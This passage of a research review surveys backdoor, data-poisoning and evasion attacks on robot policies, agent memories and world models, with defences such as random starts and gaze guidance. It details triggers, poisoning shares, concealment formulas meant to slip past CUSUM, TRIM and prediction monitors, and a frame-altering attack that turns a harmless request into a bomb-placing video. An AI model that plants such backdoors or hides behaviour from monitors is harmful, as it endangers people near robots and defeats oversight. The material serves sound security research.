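An attack on an industrial arm must also work within the limits of its controller, which rejects or stops movements that exceed set speeds and forces. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore altered only one segment of each poisoned demonstration, so that the robot let go of a screw or a coil of solder wire while lifting it. The cues that triggered the drop were common workshop objects placed away from the task. The researchers altered five recordings, a tenth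 of the total. A FANUC arm and an xArm 6 then carried out the attack in 36 of 40 runs with the cue and completed the task in 37 of 40 without it. Dropping a screw breaks no speed or force limit, so a monitor that checks only those limits would not detect it.

### Arrangements, starting positions and moments

An attacker can also use an object that already belongs in the scene as the cue, such as the inverted cup in *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The attacked model, π0, generates a movement by refining random numbers step by step. The attack mainly changes the early steps, which set the general direction. In one version, it adds a small, constant error to the movement so that the gripper just misses. The attacker needs white-box access and controls the fine-tuning.

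When An and colleagues moved the inverted cup or changed its size by a factor of two, the attack succeeded in at least 95 per cent of episodes. It succeeded in only about 10 per cent when the cup stood upright or lay on its side. The policy had therefore come to depend on the cup's orientation as well as its presence.

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting position as the trigger. They imagine an attacker who services the robot and can shift its joints slightly before a job. A search program looks for a shift small enough to look natural but large enough for a policy to learn. The altered recordings reverse the sign of every movement. This worked better than random movements, probably because the reversed ones follow a consistent pattern. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim model.

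The starting position matters to the task, unlike a lamp or a patch, because an arm that starts further to the left must move further to the right. The attack distorts this real dependence, so engineers cannot remove the problem by withholding the joint positions from the policy. To separate the backdoor's effect from that of an unfamiliar start, an experimenter would also have to run an unpoisoned robot from the same position.

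A cue can also depend on the phase of the task. In *SILENT DRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a red dot appears in the camera image only once the gripper is within 15 centimetres of its target. Many VLAs plan a series of movements from one image and carry them out before using another. If each of 50 movements is off by 1 millimetre, the arm ends up 5 centimetres from where it should be. The attack adds an error that grows along the curve

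S(τ) = 6τ⁵ − 15τ⁴ + 10τ³

where τ runs from 0 to 1 during the attack. The curve's slope and curvature are zero at both ends, so the movement contains no jolt that a monitor might detect.

Xu and colleagues altered one recording per task, about 2 per cent of all recordings. When they halved that share, some tasks had no altered recording and the attack succeeded far less often. The number of altered recordings for each task may therefore matter more than their share of the dataset.

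The table compares the attacks. Figures in brackets are for policies trained without an attack.

| Cue | Data altered | Models and tasks | Attack success | Success without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch in the image | 2.3% of images | Small network, simulated car racing | 96% | Reward 839 (841) |
| Added object | 1% of demonstrations | Four VLAs, simulated arm | 78% | 87% (91%) |
| Added cup | 2 of 202 per task | π0.5, four tasks on a real arm | 58% | 60% (63%) |
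| Workshop objects | 10% (5 recordings) | Camera-based policy, two tasks on two real industrial arms | 90% | 93% |
| Inverted cup | A small set | π0, four groups of simulated tasks | 64–100% | 83–99% (85–99%) |
| Starting position | 10% | Five models, five tasks on a real arm | 90–98% | 79–97% (80–100%) |
| Dot during the approach | 2% (1 per task) | Two VLAs, simulated arm | 93% | 92–95% (93–97%) |

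The attack success rates measure different things. An attack using an added object counted as a success only if the robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour, while one using the inverted cup or the starting position counted if the robot failed its original task in any way. By that looser standard, the rate for the added cup on the real arm would be 90 per cent instead of 58. The figure for the dot is the relative drop in the robot's success rate at its task.

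Counting failures can also make an ineffective attack look effective. Guo and colleagues repeated their test on long simulated tasks and report a 45.7 per cent attack success rate for one model. But the same poisoned model failed 51.7 per cent of those tasks when the arm started normally, so the result is no evidence that the cue had any effect.

### Is a backdoor a false belief about causes?

The racing policies' fault can reasonably be called causal mis-learning. The cloned policies accelerate because of a patch that accompanied the original driver's correct action but did not cause it, since the driver was responding to the road. De Haan and colleagues call this kind of error causal confusion, and Kalra and colleagues call the link a spurious correlation. Zhang and colleagues describe backdoors in general as learned shortcuts, so on this view an attacker deliberately plants the kind of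 shortcut that a model can also learn by accident.

However, such a policy may not have learned anything about what the cue causes. A racing driver who slows down at a yellow flag doesn't think the flag slows the car. Similarly, a policy can learn to accelerate when a patch appears without predicting that the patch will have any effect, and behaviour cloning never trains it to predict consequences. The racing data also contain no false consequence to learn. The car speeds up when the driver accelerates, with or without a patch, so a model trained to predict the car's motion from these recordings would not need to use the patch.

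Attacks that alter the recorded actions are even weaker evidence of causal mis-learning. The racing driver never reacted to the patch, but in the poisoned arm demonstrations the action does depend on the cue, because the attacker made it so. A policy that reaches for the cup has copied this rule correctly, and the error lies in its designers' trust in the wrong demonstrator. Of the attacks in the table, only the clean-label one led a policy to treat a coincidence as the cause of a demonstrator's action, and that error was about why the driver accelerated, not how the car or the road behaves.

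Experimenters could settle part of the dispute by testing two things separately. One is whether the cue controls the action, which they could test by showing the robot the same scene with and without the cue and comparing its movements, much as An and colleagues did with the three positions of the cup. Such a test can miss a backdoor that needs several cues at once, because someone who varies one cue at a time could easily conclude that none of them matters. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built backdoors of this kind that a particular instruction suppresses. On SmolVLA, their attacks succeeded 63 to 71 per cent of the time, and the model performed perfectly on clean tasks.

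Experimenters can also test whether the robot expects the cue to change what happens. If the robot has a world model, they can check its predictions directly. If it has only a policy, they could give it control of the cue and a new goal. Suppose a robot drives forward whenever a lamp is lit. The experimenters put the lamp's switch within its reach and ask it to open a gate for someone else. A robot that expects the lamp to open the gate should light the lamp, and should switch it off when asked to keep the gate shut. A habit of driving forward when the lamp is lit would explain neither action.

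If the robot does nothing useful, the result is ambiguous, because the robot may simply be unable to pursue a goal that was absent from its training. Many cloned policies would probably fail this way. None of the experiments in the table tested what the robots expected.

### False experience in a robot's memory

What a robot has learned is easier to examine if it stores its experience as separate records. *MemoGuard* (2026) describes a navigation system in which each record contains a situation, the action the robot took, the conditions for reusing that action and statistics on how it turned out. When the robot loses contact with its operators, it can reuse a remembered action instead of running a planner that needs more computation. A false record would amount to a false causal claim, for example that turning left at a certain door leads to the charging station. The system checks each record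 against the current situation before reusing it, because even a relevant memory can lead to the wrong action.

An attacker may need very few false records, because an agent that searches its memory uses only the closest matches. *AgentPoison* (2024) attacked a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, along with two agents without bodies. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the method succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with less than 0.1 per cent of the records poisoned. For the driving agent, that would be fewer than 23 records. The trigger steers the search towards the planted records, so the thousands of genuine ones have little effect on what the agent retrieves.

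Small memories are even easier to poison. Another agent in the study, which handled medical records, started with only four experiences. Nearly every attack on it worked, so the researchers enlarged its memory to about 700 experiences to make the test harder. A newly installed robot might also begin with few experiences.

The attacker may not need direct access to the memory either. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, cites an attack called MINJA that plants false records through ordinary user queries and feedback. The agent may then repeatedly retrieve these records as experience. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that automatic summaries could entrench them further by compressing them into general lessons.

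In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers in a simulated household robot's surroundings with the name of the object it was looking for, such as "cup". The robot's image-recognition model, CLIP, read the text and applied that label to the wrong object. The robot stored the label in its 3D map and later picked up the wrong object, even when the sticker was out of view. This happened in 40 of 59 episodes.

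The researchers chose those 59 episodes from 1,199 because they could clearly attribute the failures to the sticker, so the rate does not apply to household tasks in general. They also added CLIP to the robot's software because the original detector does not respond to written words. The false label lasted only until the end of the episode, and it concerned what an object was, not what would happen if the robot acted on it.

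Robots have trouble recognizing false memories even without an attacker. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tested a four-legged Spot robot that remembers where it has seen objects and checks again before relying on a memory. Its vision model sometimes missed objects that were still there. For several objects, the history of misses was exactly the same whether the object was still there or the researchers had removed it, so the robot could not tell from those misses alone whether its memory or its vision was wrong.

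*When Memory Lies* (2026) describes a test in which a language model must cross a grid of safe and dangerous squares, some of which have changed since its memory was written. The researchers measure separately whether the model detects the outdated entries and whether detecting them changes its route. A test of poisoned robot memories would also need to measure both separately, because a robot might identify a false record and still act on it.

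Planted false evidence has had large effects on software agents. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, built a test system called POTEMKIN and ran five agents based on 2024 language models about 11,000 times. In one set of tests, the agents judged claims using ten retrieved passages. Their verdicts were wrong 7.9 per cent of the time with no planted passages, 40.2 per cent with one false passage among the ten, and 55.8 per cent with three.

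In another set of tests, the researchers added fake papers that cited one another in a circle. Most agents entered these loops in a large share of runs and wasted steps there. An agent's resistance to false passages poorly predicted its resistance to the loops. POTEMKIN could measure false beliefs directly because the agents stated their verdicts. But the agents worked only with text and citations and had no sensors or bodies, so the results do not show how a robot would weigh a planted record against the outcomes of its own actions.

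## Experiments that corrupt a robot's world model

Most of the experiments so far measured what a robot did but not what it predicted would happen. An attack on a world model changes those predictions directly, and experimenters can measure the change by comparing the predictions with real outcomes.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy trained on a world model's predictions may keep the model's errors even if it never uses the model again. Engineers can also use a world model to test other systems.

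Robots that plan with a world model often use a method called model predictive control. They carry out only the first action of the best sequence they find, then observe the new situation and plan again.

A small error in the model can change the plan completely. In the gate example, a passage earns 1 point, a collision loses 3 and waiting scores 0. If the robot's model predicts that the gate opens with probability p after the robot lights a lamp, the expected score for lighting the lamp and driving is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. If the true probability is 0.7, the robot should wait, but a model that puts it at 0.8 makes the robot drive and lose 0.2 points per trial on average. Raising the estimate to 0.99 would do no further harm and would be easier to notice.

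### Finding a harmful model close to the true one

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* presents an attack called SWAAP. It targets developers who are fine-tuning a trained world model on recent recordings from their robot. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker can change only the next state, and only in a limited share of the records. The altered records therefore show false outcomes for the robot's actions.

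In the first stage, the attacker searches for a false model that would do harm if the robot planned with it:

minimize J(P, θ\*(ψ)) + λ × L(P_ψ, P)

P is how the real world responds to actions, and P_ψ is how the false model, with parameters ψ, predicts it will respond. θ\*(ψ) is the policy that looks best according to the false model, and J is the total reward that this policy earns in the real world. L is the average squared error of the false model's predictions. The attacker wants both J and L to be low, and a larger λ gives more weight to the false model's accuracy.

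The search is difficult because changing the model affects J only through the policy that the victim would choose in response. To approximate that response, the program first trains a policy for 30 steps on the current false model. It then adjusts the model and the policy together so that the policy scores lower in the real world but still scores close to the best possible inside the model. The search took one to two hours on a single graphics card.

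### Steering ordinary training towards that model

The attacker cannot install the false model, so the second stage uses the victim's own fine-tuning to move its model in that direction. The attacker picks the records that disagree most with the false model's predictions, then adjusts the next states in them to minimize

(1 − α) × (1 − cos(G_real, G_target)) + α × Σ (‖s̃′ − s′‖ − ‖P_ψ₀(s, a) − s′‖)²

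G_real is the direction in which training on the altered dataset would push the victim's parameters. G_target is the direction that would move the clean model towards the false one. The cosine is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are at right angles, so the first part of the formula rewards altered records that push the parameters towards the false model.

The second part keeps the alterations hard to notice. Here s′ is the true next state, s̃′ is the false one, and P_ψ₀(s, a) is what the clean model predicts after action a in state s. The sum is zero if every false state is as far from the truth as the clean model's prediction. For example, if the model misjudges a gripper's next position by 2 millimetres, the attacker minimizes the sum by shifting the recorded position by the same distance. The weight α sets how much concealment matters.

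This does not guarantee concealment. A detector that compares only the prediction and the record could find them 4 millimetres apart if they err in opposite directions. In the tests, the average gap between predictions and records hardly changed, but nine tenths of the records in that average were unaltered. The researchers changed the compressed codes that the model computes from observations. An attacker who could change only raw camera images would have to find images that produce the desired codes.

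### Uneven damage

The experiments mainly attacked TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model. The researchers pretrained its model on a million clean transitions, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 transitions, 10 per cent of which the attacker had altered. They ran 12 simulated tasks with ten random seeds each.

They also tested two other attacks. One used the same second stage but steered the victim towards randomly distorted outcomes instead of the harmful model. The other installed the harmful model directly, which requires far more access. The table gives the average total reward for six of the tasks. Reward scales differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

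| Task | No attack | Random distortion | SWAAP | Harmful model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP's carefully chosen false model did more damage than random distortion in ten of the 12 tasks, but the damage varied widely. It cut the agent's reward by a quarter in dog-run and by 4 per cent in cheetah-run. In push, random distortion did about twice as much harm as SWAAP, and in stack-cube the two did about the same.

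These settings favoured concealment. When the researchers lowered α from 0.99 to 0.9 in humanoid-walk, the reward fell to 521 instead of 775, though it varied greatly between episodes. At the lower setting, altering 1 per cent of the records reduced the reward only to 844, while altering 30 per cent reduced it to 242. Extra clean data weakened the attack, but with 500 altered records among 25,000, the reward was 679, still about a fifth below normal.

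The victim model did not learn everything the attacker intended. In one humanoid-walk test, fine-tuning closed only about a quarter of the gap between the clean model's predictions and the harmful model's, even though the attacker altered 30 per cent of the records and put little weight on concealment. The study shows that the victim's predictions became less accurate and its plans worse, but it reports average errors, so it does not identify which false relation between action and outcome the model learned.

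In recordings stored in sequence, each state appears twice, as the result of one action and the starting point of the next, so changing only one copy would leave an obvious mismatch. A further test changed both copies in 5 per cent of the transitions, and the humanoid-walk reward was 784. The attack also reduced the success rate of DINO-WM, a planner that works from images, from 92 to 77 per cent on a task of pushing a T-shaped block.

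### Filtering, screening and monitoring

The researchers tested SWAAP against TRIM, a method that discards suspicious records during training. TRIM compared each record with a clean reference model and dropped the 20 per cent with the largest gaps, but this made matters worse. In humanoid-walk, the reward under attack was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it, again with wide variation between episodes.

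The researchers suspect that TRIM removed clean records and kept the altered ones. If it had kept all 500 altered records, their share would have risen from 10 to 12.5 per cent. That increase alone seems too small to explain the result, since without TRIM the reward was still 317 when the attacker altered 20 per cent of the records. TRIM may also have discarded clean records that were especially useful because the model predicted them badly.

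CUSUM, another method, looks for small discrepancies that persist through a recording. It keeps a running score S:

S = max(0, previous S + r − κ)

Here r measures how far the gap between record and prediction exceeds its usual size, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If r is 1.5 at every step and κ is 1, S reaches 5 after ten steps, even though no single step would look alarming alone.

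In the push task with α at 0.1, CUSUM flagged 40 per cent of the poisoned recordings and 6 per cent of the clean ones. With α at the more cautious setting of 0.9, it flagged 8 per cent of the poisoned recordings, little better than chance, but SWAAP cut the reward by only 8 per cent. The researchers did not test detectors designed specifically to detect SWAAP.

Engineers could also monitor the model's prediction error after deployment. In the push task, SWAAP more than doubled the average relative error, from 0.080 to 0.171, which a monitor might well detect. In dog-run, where the attack did the most harm, the error rose only from 0.052 to 0.064. By the time a monitor had enough data to raise an alarm, the robot would already have been acting on the false predictions.

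### A model in which only one action is safe

SWAAP makes an agent perform badly but does not control what the agent does instead. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who publishes a ready-made world model with a backdoor. The victim downloads the model and trains a policy on its predictions, using clean data and a reward the victim chooses. The backdoor's trigger never appears during this training.

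The attacker builds the model so that

1. any image containing the trigger produces the same internal state, which the researchers call the anchor;
2. the target action, taken at the anchor, leads back to the anchor;
3. every other action leads from the anchor to a trap, a state with little reward;
4. no action leads out of the trap.

A separate part of the training keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The attacker picks an anchor that the robot also reaches in normal operation, so the victim's policy trains there without ever seeing the trigger and learns that only the target action is safe there. Later, the trigger makes the model encode the scene as the anchor, and the policy takes the target action.

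The agents were simulated walking robots, and the trigger was usually a red patch in the image.

| Task | Reward, clean model | Reward, backdoored model, no trigger | Reward, backdoored model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 958 | 961 | 42 |
| Cheetah run | 874 | 861 | 1 |
| Quadruped walk | 697 | 519 | 209 |
| Walker run | 491 | 445 | 40 |

The patch did not confuse agents that had trained on clean models. Their reward stayed at 940 in walker walk and fell only from 887 to 875 in cheetah run. The attacker's model reduced the quadruped's reward by a quarter even without the trigger, so a careful buyer might have rejected it. In the last row, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the victim used it to train an agent to run. The trigger still ruined the agent's performance, but only four of its six joints moved as the attacker wanted.

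Riaño and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the trap, the walker still performed badly when the trigger appeared, but its movements no longer resembled the target action, and their cosine similarity to it fell from 1.00 to −0.04. This indicates that the agents adopted the target action because the model predicted that everything else would fail. The result is more direct evidence of learning from false consequences than the tests of Daze, the corrupted simulator that took control away from agents, because here the researchers removed the false consequence itself. It still does not show what outcomes the finished policy predicts, since after training the policy uses the model only to encode what the robot sees.

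An agent that plans with the world model uses the model's predictions at every step, so a false prediction affects its actions immediately. For these agents, the researchers replaced the trap with training that made a simplified copy of the planner choose the target action. With the trigger present, a simulated arm's success rate fell from 78 to 11 per cent at reaching for a point and from 82 to 1 per cent at pushing a block. When the trigger disappeared, the arm resumed its task.

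*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters the world model and leaves the policy or planner unchanged. The trigger is a magenta sphere in the simulated scene that nothing can collide with. In one set of DreamerV3 tests, the average distance between the agent's actions and the target action was 0.03 while the sphere was visible, compared with 0.96 for an unattacked agent. It rose only to 0.14 after the sphere had gone. TD-MPC2 followed the target less closely, at 0.22, and returned to nearly normal behaviour once the sphere disappeared.

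Huang and colleagues' description of the attack as steering the agent's imagination fits TD-MPC2 better than DreamerV3. DreamerV3's policy chooses an action from the current internal state without comparing predicted futures, and the part of the attack that produces the target action works by changing that state. That part may therefore have changed what the agent recognizes in the scene rather than what it expects its actions to cause.

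### Altered frames that make predictions collapse

A world model can also mislead a robot without having learned anything false. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of world-model security that a model used to generate training data "is also a poisoning source". *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* describes an attack that exploits this with recordings that look safe. The attacker changes only the colours in some video frames and leaves the world model's parameters unchanged.

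One of its two attacks, visual transition hijacking, applies the method of Daze to a learned simulator. The attacker places a trigger object in the recorded scene and adjusts the frame to make the model predict the original scene, without the trigger, if the robot takes the target action. For any clearly different action, the attacker aims to make the prediction as unlike the normal one as possible, which in practice makes the predicted images useless. A policy trained on these predictions can complete its task only if it takes the target action whenever the trigger appears.

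The researchers used DINO-WM as a training environment for a simple task in which an agent must get past a wall to reach a goal. They altered 5 per cent of the starting images and trained policies with PPO, using five random seeds. They tested the policies in the task's original simulator. When the trigger was present, the poisoned policies chose the target action far more often than unpoisoned ones. In one example, the agent moved into the bottom right corner and failed. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies performed as well as the unpoisoned ones. The researchers describe this as the first backdoor planted in a reinforcement learning policy solely by manipulating a world model's inputs.

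This attack changes a cause-and-effect relationship only within the world model's predictions. The original simulator never penalized the other actions. The policies learned from the collapsed predictions, though the test measured only their actions.

Another model, r2Dreamer, was much harder to manipulate. Even from an image of pure noise, it predicted a believable sequence of events. A wrong action therefore led to a different but plausible scene, which could be better or worse for the agent. To make the attack work, the researchers had to push the predictions towards scenes that the model rated as poor and alter 25 per cent of the starting images.

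The researchers also attacked Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large model trained on real-world video. Altered frames distorted its predictions less the closer the chosen action was to the target action. A backdoor needs this pattern, but they did not train a policy on the predictions, so they measured only the attack's effect on the model.

### A hidden instruction in the picture

The paper's other attack, visual prompt hijacking, targets models that generate a video of a robot following a written instruction. The attacker alters the starting frame so that the model treats a harmless instruction as a dangerous one. A user might ask for a video of the robot picking up a toy train and get one of it putting a bomb in a gift box.

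The researchers adapted Cosmos to simulated kitchen and gift-box scenes with nine dangerous objects. For each object and condition, they made five altered images and generated four videos from each image. They judged by eye whether the robot's movements would have completed the dangerous task. The table gives averages over the nine objects.

| | Familiar camera position | Unfamiliar camera position |
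|---|---|---|
| Attack, vague instruction | 15% | 42% |
| Attack, specific instruction | 4% | 26% |
| No attack | 1% | 1% |

Success rates varied widely around the averages. With an unfamiliar camera position and a vague instruction, the attack succeeded in every video with a gun but in only 5 per cent of those with a bottle of oil. A seller of recordings could choose objects and camera positions that favour the attack. The filter supplied with Cosmos did not flag any of the attacks.

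In many of the successful videos, the dangerous object turned into the one the user had asked for. For example, the arm might reach for a cheese grater that became a steak just before the arm picked it up, so a policy that copied the movement would pick up the grater. Such a video misrepresents which object to handle, but not what picking it up would cause.

The researchers had meant to train a VLA on such videos but could not, so their proposal that an altered frame could lead to a dangerous VLA remains untested. Training a VLA requires a record of the robot's actions, which a second model has to infer from the video. That model was too inaccurate on the new scenes, and in some videos the robot gripped objects in impossible ways or objects appeared from nowhere.

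### Plausible predictions, wrong actions

Some recent robot models, called world-action models, predict both the future and the robot's next actions. An engineer might try to check such a robot by looking at its predicted future before it moves. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether an attacker could change the actions while leaving the predicted future much the same. This is an evasion attack on a model that has already been trained, so the robot doesn't learn anything from it.

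The attacker intercepts the camera image and adds a faint disturbance, about 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. To find it, the attacker queries the model 17 times each time the robot plans. One version of the attack simply maximizes the change in the actions. The other also penalizes changes in the predicted future:

maximize (change in actions) − λ × (change in predicted future)

The largest drop in success was from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. But that model does not predict the future when it runs, so the result cannot show a mismatch between prediction and action. The table gives LIBERO success rates for the two models that do make predictions when they run.

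| Condition | Predicts future and actions together | Predicts future first, then actions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Random noise of the same strength | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Attack on actions only | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Attack that also protects the predicted future | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that random noise is much weaker than their attacks. The difference seems smaller in their results, where noise alone causes a drop nearly three quarters as large as the attack on actions does in each model. On RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, the attack on actions lowered these two models' success rates by 7 and 18 percentage points.

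The evidence that the predicted future stays the same is also limited. At similar strength, the attack designed to protect the predicted future changed it by an average of 13.04, only 7 per cent less than the other attack's 14.01. However, the sizes of these changes overlapped considerably between failed and successful runs, whereas actions tended to change more in failed runs. A monitor that checked only the predicted future would therefore miss many failures.

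If a world-action model correctly predicts that lighting a lamp will leave a gate shut, its actions may still follow some other association with the lamp. An engineer testing what a robot has learned about cause and effect therefore has to check both whether its predictions are true and whether its actions depend on them.

### How much the attacker must know

SWAAP's main tests assume that the attacker has white-box access to the victim's architecture, parameters and training objective, and can collect data from a clean copy of the environment. The attacks on video frames also require access to the world model's parameters. *Targeting World Models* argues that such access is realistic for large models. Training Cosmos took 4,096 high-end processors, so most robot developers will probably use a public model that an attacker can also download.

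The argument is weaker for a model that a company has since fine-tuned on private data, because the attacker would know only the parameters from before fine-tuning. An attacker who publishes the world model avoids this problem, since the victim uses parameters that the attacker chose. Riaño and colleagues needed to know whether the victim would train a policy or use a planner, but not the victim's reward or goal.

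In *BadWAM*, an attacker with white-box access to the parameters reduced the success rates of the two models that predict a future to 49.2 and 52.8 per cent, 12 to 13 points lower than with queries alone. The query-only attack is limited in practice because it requires control of the camera stream and the prototype's search took several seconds or more for each plan. All the tests took place in simulation.

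One preliminary test of SWAAP gave the attacker less knowledge. The attacker used a world model trained only on the soccer task to prepare false records for a victim whose model covered many tasks and encoded observations differently. The victim's average reward fell from 1,380 to 1,115 in soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 in push, with wide variation in both. The researchers set α to 0.1 for this test, which put little weight on concealment. They did not test whether an attacker with so little knowledge could also get the false records past a CUSUM check.

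## Defences that help a learner tell causes from correlates

Recordings of a demonstrator usually fit more than one explanation of the demonstrator's actions, so a learner needs more information to choose between them. In 2019, De Haan and colleagues got this information by trying out policies or asking the expert. Later methods use random starting positions, records of where people look, the outcomes of trial runs, or labels that mark disturbed sensor readings. An attacker who can also control this extra information can usually get around the defence.

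Most of these methods target accidental correlations. Guo and colleagues, whose robots learn from operators' corrections, concluded in November 2026 that each known form of causal confusion had needed its own fix, apart from the general but demanding remedy of asking the expert during training. Nobody had shown that a fix for one form works for another. Among the main methods below, only the causal inference Q-network has been tested against a deliberate attack. One can only infer from the other methods' designs how well they would withstand one.

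### Random starting positions

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe a way to find cues like the dashboard brake light without asking the expert anything or knowing the reward. Engineers only have to choose the state in which each recording starts. The method works as follows:

1. A neural network compresses each camera image into a few numbers. Ideally, each number describes one thing in the scene, such as the colour of a light.
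2. The engineers start each recording from a random state, for example with random positions and speeds, and the expert takes over.
3. For each number, the algorithm looks for a state variable that is statistically related both to that number in the first image and to one of the expert's first few actions. If it finds none, it masks the number, and the policy trains without it.

The test uses only the first image, in which the brake light still shows what happened before the recording began. The light is unrelated to the random starting state, so the algorithm masks it. A moment later, the light shows how the expert reacted to that state, and almost everything in the scene is related to everything else.

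Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings, the algorithm almost never masks a true cause. They assume that the expert uses only observations that reflect the real state, keeps the same way of reacting over time, and reacts within a fixed number of steps. If the expert brakes for pedestrians, a pedestrian's position must therefore influence the image and, through it, the expert's action. Because the random starts cover every possible position, both the image and the action vary with the pedestrian's position. Other hidden influences could hide this only by cancelling it exactly, which has probability zero. The statistical test then finds that the position is related to both the image and the action, so the pedestrian stays visible to the policy.

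There is no matching guarantee that the algorithm removes every false cue. A second theorem shows only that random starts never stop it from masking a false cue it would otherwise have masked.

Tests of the method used a cart that balances a pole and a two-jointed arm that reaches for a dot. A coloured mark in the corner of the image showed the expert's previous action. The masked policies did much better than ordinary behaviour cloning in both tasks. With the cart, they did nearly as well as policies whose designers had covered the mark by hand. With the arm, a gap remained, probably because the network had not cleanly separated the mark from the rest of the image.

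If the engineers at the gate know about the timer and set it at random before each recording, an attacker who lights the lamp on a schedule prepared in advance fails, because the lamp no longer matches the timer. An attacker who can see each new setting can still match the lamp to it. The algorithm then keeps the lamp, because both the lamp and the operator's driving are related to the timer. Editing the recordings afterwards is even easier. In the racing game, Kalra and colleagues pasted a red patch only into images in which the driver accelerated. Acceleration depends on where the car starts, so the patch would too, and with enough recordings the algorithm would keep it. An attacker could also delete recordings to hide a real relationship, causing the algorithm to mask a true cause.

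Shao later described this method and several others in a common framework, in which a hidden factor, such as a hazard on the road, both makes the driver brake and turns on the light. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tests larger simulated robots with hidden factors. In one task, a four-legged robot in a windy maze cannot sense which way its body faces but has a compass that the wind disturbs. Policies that use the compass turn into walls when the wind changes direction. The causal methods ignore the compass and steer by position, joint angles and speeds. A policy that ignores a sensor also can't be misled by someone who later falsifies that sensor, but it loses any true information the sensor carried.

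### Searching for features inside a robot policy

The 2019 method required each input to describe a separate factor, which is hard to achieve with camera images. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* argues that this separation is unnecessary, because the rule linking the expert's action to its causes can be learnable even when the inputs influence one another. It presents Causal-ACT, a version of the ACT policy, which predicts a whole sequence of movements from each image.

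A standard vision network turns the image into 153,600 numbers, and the program applies the 2019 method to them. It trains one policy with many random masks, each blanking some of the numbers, then picks a mask based on the rewards earned in trial runs. There are 2¹⁵³⁶⁰⁰ possible masks, so the search can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

In the test, a simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other. Six other cubes were in the scene throughout training, and the researchers then removed them. With the cubes present, ACT succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes and Causal-ACT in 96 per cent. The table shows the results without them, averaged over three training runs with 50 episodes each.

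| Policy | Success after removal of the six cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, trained with varying numbers of cubes | 34–91% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, mask chosen by the search | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 2% |

Training with random masks produced much of the improvement, and the search produced the rest. Varying the number of cubes in training worked better still, with 91 per cent success, but only when every number from one to six was equally common. When the researchers favoured crowded scenes, success was between 34 and 61 per cent. Varying the number of cubes also required new demonstrations.

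The six cubes never moved or changed colour during training, so they carried no information about the right movement. The experiment shows that Causal-ACT copes better when a constant part of the scene disappears. Finding a cue that accompanies the right action is a different problem, because the search would have to run where the cue misleads the policy. A backdoor's trigger is normally absent from the search's runs, so masks that keep the features that respond to it would earn as much reward as masks that drop them.

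*What Matters, When?* (2026) builds on the Causal-ACT work by diagnosing in more detail which visual cues mislead a policy, which object in the task the policy gets wrong as a result, and when the mistake starts to affect its behaviour.

### Recording where people look

People tend to look at whatever they are reacting to. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use this to guide behaviour cloning. An eye tracker records the demonstrator's gaze, and a program turns it into a map of the image that is bright where the person looked. The map includes fainter spots for the moments just before and after, since people remember what they have seen and often look at an object before they need it. Training then minimizes

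imitation error + λ × (difference between the gaze map and the network's activity map)

The activity map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest response in the network's last image-processing layer. A larger λ pushes the network harder to respond to the places where the person looked. The robot needs no gaze data after training.

The method assumes that false cues do not influence where experts look. If so, a policy that depended only on the gaze map would be immune to those cues. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts get distracted and that a policy usually needs more information than where someone looked, so they use the gaze map as guidance rather than as a filter.

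The Atari data for GABRIL consisted of 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 games. A second version also showed the player's previous action on the screen. On this version, GABRIL scored on average 27.1 per cent higher than ordinary cloning, compared with 13.0 per cent higher on the unaltered games. However, it recovered only part of the performance lost to the cue. GABRIL with the cue on the screen scored higher than ordinary cloning without it in only four of the 15 games. In the driving simulator CARLA, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent on new ones, though these results come from only one trained model per method. GABRIL was not designed for the copycat problem, in which the false cue lies in the sequence of images rather than in one part of the picture.

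Later studies applied the idea to robot arms and found that λ must be small. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.2 per cent with moderate guidance, about the same as without any, and 41.6 per cent with strong guidance. In *GazeAct* (2026), the average over four tasks rose from 64 to 77 per cent at the weakest setting, but the strongest reduced it to 38 per cent.

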